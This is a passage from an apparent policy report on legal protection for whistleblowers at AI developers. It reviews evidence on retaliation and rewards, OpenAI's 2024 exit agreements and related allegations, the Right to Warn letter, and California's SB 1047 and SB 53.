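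Looking only at famous cases also skews particular figures. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so the 13% figure for anonymity is almost certainly too low. In a larger sample of corporate frauds, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that the employee was not individually identified in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. The retaliation rate could be too high, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or too low, because an employer who silences someone quickly may prevent any story from appearing. Among the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly altered.

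The finding about moral motives has more support. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim et al., 2010) studied 26 people who had helped bring fraud cases against drug companies. The law offered them a share of the proceeds, but their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems.

For AI, the most useful result is probably that whistleblowers move from internal to external reporting. A law that protects only one of these channels would leave many of them exposed at some stage. The figures on anonymity are harder to apply to AI, because the median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees, while only a team of ten at an AI developer may know about a dangerous test result. A manager could often guess who had reported it.

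### Retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley

Official records include everyone who files a complaint, so they avoid the bias towards famous cases. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) covers all of the more than 700 administrative decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision. Employees file complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA investigates, and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

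In the first three years of whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, OSHA decided 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative law judges at the Department of Labor found for the employee in 6 of 93 cases (6.5%). Another 57 complaints to OSHA ended in settlements, but the department would not tell Richard Moberly, who studied the cases, how much the employers had paid.

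Employees have not done better since. Moberly noted that none won at OSHA in fiscal year 2006, and OSHA's figures for 2007 and 2008 contain no wins either. The most recent official figures cover fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Over those six years OSHA recorded 803 outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley:

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 |
| Settled | 156 |
| Dismissed | 466 |
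| Moved to federal court | 89 |
| Withdrawn | 83 |

Employees won 1.9% of the complaints that OSHA decided one way or the other, which is how Moberly counted. In 2023, they won two cases, settled 17 and lost 73. Nuclear workers also rarely win outright, although their protections are among the more complete in American law. Of their 159 outcomes over the same six years, OSHA found for the worker in two, and 43 were settlements.

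A low win rate does not by itself prove that the law is failing. Employers' lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that employees lose because their complaints are weak. Strong cases may also settle before anyone decides them, although some employers settle weak ones to avoid bad publicity. The law may even deter the most blatant retaliation, in which case the clearest complaints never arise. Moberly accepted that he could not tell how many of the complaints deserved to succeed. He could, however, show why they failed:

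| Reason for the employer's win | OSHA (324 cases) | Judges (83 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| Law did not cover the employer | 15% | 29% |
| Report was not about a listed kind of misconduct | 18% | 24% |
| Report did not contribute to the punishment | 35% | 22% |

These are the most common reasons, and some decisions gave more than one. In 95% of the cases that employers won before judges, the judge relied at least partly on a legal defect such as a missed deadline, rather than deciding solely on why the employer had punished the employee.

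Congress has since extended the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days, and both Congress and the Supreme Court, in *Lawson*, have widened coverage, but disputes continue. In September 2025, a Labor Department appeals board revived a claim that a judge had dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*. The claimant, who worked for a Walmart contractor, said that his employer had retaliated when he threatened to report it for giving Walmart false inventory data.

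An older ruling could matter to AI developers that plan to sell shares to the public. A judge held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover a company that had filed a registration statement that was not yet in effect. On that reading, employees could lack the law's whistleblower protection in the months before a listing, when the company has an especially strong reason to reassure investors.

The subject of a report was as much of an obstacle to protection as coverage was. One employee reported that his company was releasing sludge water into the groundwater. A judge dismissed his claim because the report neither alleged fraud nor involved securities. Another employee complained that a colleague was using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring coworkers. That report was protected because the sculptor had "undoubtedly used the mail or wires" and might therefore have committed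 mail or wire fraud. An engineer who relies on a fraud statute for protection when reporting a dangerous model is in much the same position as the employee who reported the sludge.

Causation was the main obstacle at OSHA. Employees won 13 of the 121 cases where it was the only issue left. Before judges, they won five of nine such cases. Moberly suspected that OSHA was applying the burden of proof too strictly, partly because it lacked money for investigations. The gap is large, but nine cases are too few to prove this. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Murray v. UBS* should help employees with causation, but the official figures end before it.

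OSHA's resources may shrink further. The Labor Department's 2027 budget proposal would leave the agency with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle only workplace-safety claims, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The SEC can also punish retaliation, but rarely does. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the SEC had brought five retaliation cases by November 2024, more than a decade after its whistleblower programme began, and that it cannot reverse a dismissal.

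The Sarbanes-Oxley record is more useful for drafting an AI whistleblower law than for predicting how many people would use it. Legislators can avoid some of the earlier law's failures by giving employees a long time to file complaints, covering private companies and protecting reports of danger, but proving why someone lost her job would still be difficult.

### What makes employees come forward

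Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, ahead of industry regulators and the media (13% each), auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%). The true share for employees may be higher, because some journalists and regulators may have acted on secret tips from inside the company.

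The paper's explanation is that employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas outsiders have to look for it. This should apply at least as strongly to AI. The companies in the study were large, and most were watched by shareholders, analysts and the financial press. A private AI developer has fewer such observers, so its employees probably expose a larger share of any deception that is discovered.

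Whistleblower protection is less effective when only a few people know about a deception, because there are fewer potential witnesses and most of them may be involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection in Sarbanes-Oxley had increased whistleblowing by employees. Their data end only two years after the Act, which is early to judge it. The study also includes only detected frauds, so it would miss any that employees stopped quietly at an early stage because they were protected.

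Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of retaliation costs more directly in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). American states raise unemployment benefits at different times, and each increase makes losing a job slightly less costly. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA. Workers do not control when a state changes its benefits, so this is fairly good evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet.

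The evidence on unemployment benefits is a poor guide to the size of the effect at an AI developer, because these benefits replace a substantial part of an ordinary wage but very little of what an engineer at a leading AI developer earns. A law would have to restore her shares as well as her salary to reduce her losses by a similar proportion. Even that would not help if other companies refused to hire her. One specialist told GAO that whistleblowers may fear blacklisting across their field more than punishment by their own employer, and Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit.

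### Unfounded reports

Protection can also encourage people to make false or mistaken accusations. In *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider examined this problem with a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could break the rules and could dismiss unproductive employees. Employees could report their employer, truthfully or not, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate.

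When the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe that misconduct had occurred, employees made more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, because reporting could save an unproductive employee from dismissal. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, so employers were less deterred from misconduct. Protection that required supporting facts reduced these problems.

An experiment of this kind can isolate the effect of a rule because the researchers know which reports are true, but it cannot show how often AI engineers would lie to keep their jobs. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger risk in AI, where test results are often ambiguous, but they burden investigators in the same way as lies do.

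The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that developers make 1,000 statements about safety to outsiders, that 50 of them are deceptive, and that for each statement there is one employee who can check it. The law protects reports based on a reasonable belief. Employees report 60% of the deceptive statements and, by mistake, 2% of the honest ones. They therefore make 30 sound reports and 19 unfounded ones.

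Now suppose the law requires only that employees report in good faith. More people come forward, some with weak evidence. Employees report 80% of the deceptive statements, but also 6% of the honest ones.

| Illustrative case | Sound reports | Unfounded reports | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Good faith only | 40 | 57 | 41% |
| Reasonable belief, with only 10 deceptive statements | 6 | 20 | 23% |

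The looser standard brings in ten more sound reports and 38 more unfounded ones. Whether that helps depends on how many reports the agency can investigate. If it can investigate all 97, it finds 40 deceptions instead of 30. If it has time for only 49 and picks them at random, it finds about 20, fewer than under the stricter standard. Agencies do not pick at random, and an engineer who attaches a test log makes the choice easier. But the SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort through them.

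In the last row of the table, deception is rare. The employees are as careful as in the first row, but more than three-quarters of their reports are unfounded because there are so many honest statements that they can mistake for deception. A high proportion of unfounded reports therefore does not prove that employees are careless or malicious.

A law can also set different thresholds for protecting an employee and for investigating her employer. It could forbid a developer to fire an engineer for an honest mistake in her report, while leaving the agency free to set the report aside. The agency would still have to read the report, but her job would not depend on the agency's workload.

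### The case for and against rewards

The best-known evidence for paying whistleblowers comes from American health care. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of the country's health care, so these rewards are available more often in health care than in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for several of the many other differences between health care and other industries. The successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. In a 2007 draft, they also reported that the rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

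Rewards may also prevent fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the whistleblower provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, which pays for tips to the SEC, made corporate financial fraud 12–22% less likely, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* In a study of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that whistleblower suits saved the government about ten times what it collected in settlements, according to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*. Law firms that represent whistleblowers have an interest in publicising such results. The Medicare figure is also based on four types of fraud that left a trail of payments Leder-Luis could measure, and misleading claims about AI risk would seldom leave such a trail.

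Business groups object that rewards tempt employees to bypass internal channels, so companies lose the chance to correct problems early. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (Hutt and Dolinsky, 2011), written for an institute of the US Chamber of Commerce, called for a cap on awards and an incentive to report internally. Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* proposed limiting the reward to 10% for anyone who sues without first using the employer's reporting system.

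Whistleblowers' lawyers reply that most employees already go to their employer first. *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024) reports that one of these lawyers, Stephen Kohn, found that over 90% of retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank in an eight-year period involved internal reports. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because employers can retaliate only against people they know or suspect have reported, so employees who tip off the SEC in secret rarely appear in such cases. Beri and Baker's even split between internal and external first reports may be closer to the truth, although their sample is also biased.

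Another objection is that rewards attract bad information. Casey and Niblett built an economic model in which employees know how good their evidence is. Someone who sues under the False Claims Act bears costs if she loses, so a person with weak evidence stays away. Someone who sends a tip to the SEC doesn't take on those costs. Casey and Niblett concluded that higher costs and lower rewards can often improve enforcement. Their argument is less convincing for AI, because an engineer with an ambiguous test result may not know how strong her evidence is. High costs could then deter cautious employees but not overconfident ones.

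According to Beri and Baker, rewards on balance make people more likely to report wrongdoing, although experiments conflict on whether money drives out moral motives, as some critics fear. Their own cases provide little evidence on the effect of rewards, since only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

Rewards for AI whistleblowers would have to be large to matter. The SEC pays its 10–30% share only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. A $2 million fine would produce a reward of $200,000 to $600,000, at best about a year's pay for an engineer at Anthropic. The engineer might also own shares that lose value because of her report, even if nobody retaliates. Beri and Baker therefore recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage unless the fines are very large. They add that the reward must stay below the fine, because otherwise an employee and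 her company could break the law together and split the profit.

Whistleblowers also cannot count on being paid. The number of people who received SEC awards fell from 116 in fiscal year 2021 to 47 in 2024, according to GAO. Global Investigations Review (2026) reported that the SEC denied more than 85% of award claims in 2025 and has since decided to cut payouts. Former SEC lawyers blamed a change of priorities under the Trump administration. If an employee gives up her equity in the hope of an award, whether she receives one will therefore depend partly on how a future administration runs the programme.

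## OpenAI's exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and California's SB 1047 in 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. When this became public, it made whistleblower protection a political issue in the AI industry. Within four months, whistleblowers complained to the SEC, current and former employees published a list of demands, and California's legislature passed a bill that met some of those demands.

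### Exit agreements and vested equity

Staff at private technology companies receive much of their pay as equity that vests (becomes theirs) over several years. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose vested equity, often worth millions of dollars. Such threats to vested equity are uncommon in Silicon Valley, although nondisclosure agreements are common there.

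The following week, Vox published internal documents that showed how the threat worked. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. OpenAI put the non-disparagement promise in that release. In at least two cases it gave people only seven days to sign, and refused one person's request for another week to review the documents.

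One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's shareholders can sell their shares for cash. He would have kept his equity but had no practical way to sell it.

The promise covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and its wording did not exempt true ones. A former engineer could have broken it by accurately writing that the company had misled an evaluator.

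Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). He expected to give up equity that he estimated at 85% of his family's wealth, and that the New York Times later put at about $1.7 million. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

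Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023, and that Kwon had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Executives do sign long documents without reading them, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the provision, but that explanation is less convincing for Kwon's letter.

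OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers within a week. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI did not at first promise to let everyone take part in tender offers, although a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

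Secrecy made the release hard to check. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that over 500 people might have signed such agreements and found only five who had publicly said they had been released. One former employee hesitated to mention being released because the agreement's existence was still confidential.

Some of the people on the list later evaluated or regulated AI, at organisations such as METR and the American and British AI safety institutes. Several of them replied that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed but had recently been released. She wrote that she had always assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her view, researchers were kept quiet more by confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power, such as their ability to collaborate less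 on research, than by the clause. If she is right, abolishing non-disparagement clauses would solve only a small part of the problem, because someone who reports a misleading safety claim usually must use confidential information.

Barnes also liked a proposal that companies mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously add public caveats or contradictions. This could work well for promises such as a commitment to stop development at a given level of capability. Employees would not have to accuse anyone or decide whether a law had been broken.

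### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 a letter leaked in which anonymous whistleblowers urged the SEC to act on a formal complaint they had filed about OpenAI's agreements. Their law firm, in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), listed four alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
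- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep the agreements themselves secret, although they contained violations;
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and current employees about their rights. The complaint is confidential, so outsiders have had to judge the case mainly from The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) and the seven-page letter it described. OpenAI told the newspaper that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

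Senator Charles Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman to ask how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed. The number of requests matters because a consent clause can silence people even if the company never refuses anyone, since an employee who doesn't want her employer to know about a report will not ask for permission to make it.

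The allegations fell under Rule 21F-17, which covers only communication with the SEC. Even if the SEC had upheld all of them, an employee who told a government AI institute that a model was dangerous would not have been protected. In September 2024, the SEC announced penalties against seven companies over similar agreements, but OpenAI was not among them.

### What insiders said the company had concealed

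Three allegations about safety also became public in 2023 and 2024. They differ in who was allegedly misled and how strong the evidence is.

OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to put the public good ahead of profit, and it got most of its information about the company from Altman. The directors dismissed him in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, gave her reasons in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked.

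Toner's general charge is hard to test, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives a specific example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Its records could show whether Altman's statement was false, but not whether he knew it was false at the time.

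Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the basis for the old board's decision to remove Altman. This does not directly contradict Toner, since directors can lose trust in an executive over false answers without believing that a product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the firm judged particular statements.

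The second allegation concerns a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft gave some Bing users a version of GPT-4 before the joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, had reviewed it. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. After Kokotajlo described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft denied that it had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had.

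More evidence emerged in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, confirmed the sequence of events, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board could not trust the information it received. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but it was deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, not whether anyone had deceived the board.

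The early test clearly happened, but the evidence of deception is weaker. The test bypassed the safety board, and the directors heard about it late, from someone other than the person who should have told them. But silence about it at one meeting could reflect either a decision to hide the test or a failure to see that it mattered.

The third allegation concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests into about a week to meet a self-imposed launch date. In his letter, Grassley repeated their claim that the company had "skirted" its safety protocols. OpenAI may have misled the public and the White House, because it had promised the government in July 2023 to test its models inside and outside the company before releasing them. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had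 been stressful for its teams.

Both accounts of GPT-4o may be true, because OpenAI could have completed every test on its list without leaving enough time to do them well. OpenAI published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the launch, and rated the overall risk as medium. Rushing the tests would be deception only if OpenAI had told someone that they were more thorough than they were.

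An employee reporting any of these three matters in 2024 would have had weak legal protection. No American law required a safety review before a company released a model. Misleading a nonprofit's directors is not in itself securities fraud. A lawyer might have argued that misleading them breached the duties of people who run a Californian charity, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protected the report, but few employees would risk their jobs on that argument. Toner said that two executives had felt unable to share their experiences of Altman with the board until October 2023. They then sent screenshots and other documents.

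### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The Information, a technology news site, reported at the time that the company had dismissed him for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. The alleged leak was a different document, containing ideas about the safety and security measures that AGI would require. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback,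 after removing anything he thought sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he considered public knowledge. He also said that OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI disputes the connection. A spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

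Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the dismissal records. But even if Aschenbrenner's account was true, the law might not have protected him. Three outside researchers are not a recognised channel under section 1102.5, and a document about future precautions does not disclose a violation. The board members were a better channel for his security memo, but poor security is not necessarily illegal. If the memo had qualified for protection and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him anyway over the document he shared with the researchers, because California's burden of proof works as in *Murray v. UBS*.

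Aschenbrenner's case also shows why employers worry about letting staff decide what is confidential. He judged the document safe to share, and his employer disagreed. A rule that protects outside consultation needs some way to decide whether a document is confidential before an employee shares it.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven, including Kokotajlo, were from OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

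The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise these concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to those bodies or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
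4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle, which goes furthest, is that employees should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. The signatories accepted that employees should try such a process first once it was in place.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second principle, which also calls for access to regulators and an independent organisation. Anthropic, which had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, began removing them that month. One of its founders said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity.

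The signatories did not define "risk-related concerns". The risks they listed ranged from worsening inequality and misinformation to loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. The table applies their term, and the two legal standards introduced earlier, to some possible reports.

| What the employee reports | Violation standard | Danger standard | "Risk-related concern" |
|---|---|---|---|
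| A model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and the company told an evaluator that it could not | Only if a law forbids misleading the evaluator | Probably protected | Yes |
| A partner released a low-risk model before its safety review | Not protected in 2024 | Not protected | Yes |
| The company squeezed a month of tests into a week | Not protected in 2024 | Only if the employee knows of a specific danger | Yes |
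| The company's products will make society less equal | Not protected | Not protected | Yes |

The signatories' term covers the India test, which a danger standard would miss because the model posed little risk. Employees still have good reason to report a skipped review, since a company that ignores its procedures for a harmless model may do the same for a dangerous one. But the term also covers general objections to the company's business and almost any disagreement about strategy at a company whose staff argue about risk every day.

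The signatories argued that reports about lawful conduct should be protected because the law does not yet cover many of the risks, which is the usual argument for a danger standard. They added that developers had only weak duties to share information about those risks with governments and none to share it with the public. Lawrence Lessig, the group's unpaid lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense" in remarks that TIME quoted. The events of the previous two years support the signatories' argument. Outsiders would want to know about events like the India test and the hurried GPT-4o launch, but neither clearly broke a law.

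Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the most forceful objection to the Right to Warn letter. He supported whistleblower protection in principle but argued that the letter's proposals would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion, which could itself be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to publish what they heard. That would leave fewer people in a position to notice deception.

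The fourth principle is vulnerable to this objection because the employee would decide whether other processes had failed. Someone who reports a weakness in a model's safeguards and gets no answer for a month might reasonably conclude that those processes had failed. Publishing the weakness would then warn the public but also show criminals how to exploit it. A confidential report to a regulator carries much less of this risk and lets investigators discard complaints that are only about strategy. The objections to breadth are therefore strongest against public disclosure and fairly weak against reports to officials.

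Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also raised the problem of how little the signatories revealed about what they had seen. They may have had no dramatic secrets to reveal, but people still bound by confidentiality agreements would also be expected to say little.

### SB 1047

California nearly enacted a danger standard that summer. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it as written, publish a redacted version and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

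The whistleblower clauses barred these developers from preventing or punishing an employee's report to the state attorney general or Labor Commissioner if the employee had reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking its main duties under the bill, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The second ground applied even if the employer had complied with every law. It also covered models below the size threshold, which probably included GPT-4.

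SB 1047 defined employees to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing these risks. That could have closed part of the gap in section 1102.5's coverage of contractors.

SB 1047's prohibition on deception added little to existing law. The bill prohibited "false or materially misleading statements" about a developer's safety and security protocol, but only where they also violated California's unfair competition laws or another state law. A false statement was also not one of the two grounds for a protected report to the attorney general. An employee who reported one would have had to show that it also indicated a breach of the developer's main duties or an unreasonable risk, or else rely on section 1102.5.

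The internal channel was better suited to reports of deception. Developers would have had to let employees and contractors report anonymously if they believed in good faith that the company had made false or materially misleading statements about its protocol, or had failed to disclose known risks to employees. The company would have had to investigate and give the person who made the report monthly updates. It would also have had to pass reports at least quarterly to officers and directors who were not implicated, so OpenAI's directors would not have had to depend on a chance meeting in a hallway for such information.

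Under SB 1047, the engineer with the test logs could have told the attorney general that the finished model was capable of a serious cyberattack, provided the likely damage was large enough. She could also have used the internal channel to report the false statement made to the evaluator, if it concerned the safety protocol. But the bill would not have protected her for telling the evaluator or a journalist, so it fell well short of the signatories' third and fourth principles.

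OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate the risks of advanced models. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory of the Right to Warn letter, publicly supported the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

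Newsom did not criticise the whistleblower clauses, and his main complaint hardly applied to them, because they covered dangerous models of any size at the companies concerned. The clauses failed because they were part of a much larger bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Early in 2025, before the report was final, Wiener reintroduced the whistleblower protections in a much narrower bill, SB 53.

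## How California's SB 53 defined a false safety statement in 2025

The spring 2025 drafts of SB 53 protected employees who reported developers' false statements about AI risk, but did not ban the statements themselves. The version Governor Newsom signed on 29 September banned some false statements and protected employees who reported violations of that ban. The attorney general could now enforce the ban, but employees had to consider whether a false statement was also illegal.

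### From the spring draft to the signed law

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the draft of 27 March. Under that draft, an employee could go to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with power to investigate. She needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk" or that the developer had made "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk". The committee reasoned that most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate AI models without inside information. It received no timely opposition to the bill, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a 13 to 0 vote in favour.

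Under this wording, an employee did not have to judge whether the statement was important or why the company had made it. But a false claim about what a model could do was not obviously a statement about the *management* of risk. The draft also required an anonymous internal channel for reports of critical risk but not for reports of false statements. And because the draft did not make the false statements illegal, the attorney general might have received a well-founded report and been unable to bring a case.

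By July, Wiener had expanded the bill into a general transparency law. That version prohibited "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and let employees report any violation of the bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The committee extended the ban to statements about whether a developer was following its own safety protocol.

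A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban had no intent standard. It wanted the bill to cover only statements made "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". It also argued that the bill's definition of "employee", which included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, could later cause confusion about who legally counts as an employee. It suggested protecting employees and contractors together as "covered persons" instead.

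The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 2 September version, still described protection for contractors. The 5 September version left them out. Its new term, "covered employee", resembled the coalition's suggestion but excluded the contractors the coalition had been willing to include. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists this change among several made to address opposition. The bill had also gained an exception for statements made in good faith and lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

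| | March draft | July draft, as amended in committee | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of a false statement | Not prohibited, but employees could report it | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Subject of the statement | Management of critical risk | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the safety protocol | The same, but the rule on compliance applies only to large developers |
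| Must it be material? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | Over 100 | Over 50 | Over 50 |

The committee summarised the change in penalties as a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. That is correct, but the higher figure applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For lesser violations the maximum went up:

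| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July | Maximum in the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

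The signed law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. But a developer that knowingly lied about having run a safety test, without endangering anyone, would have risked at most $100,000 under the July draft and now risks up to $1 million. That is still small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as "large", would pay at most 0.2% of its revenue per violation.

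### Which statements are illegal

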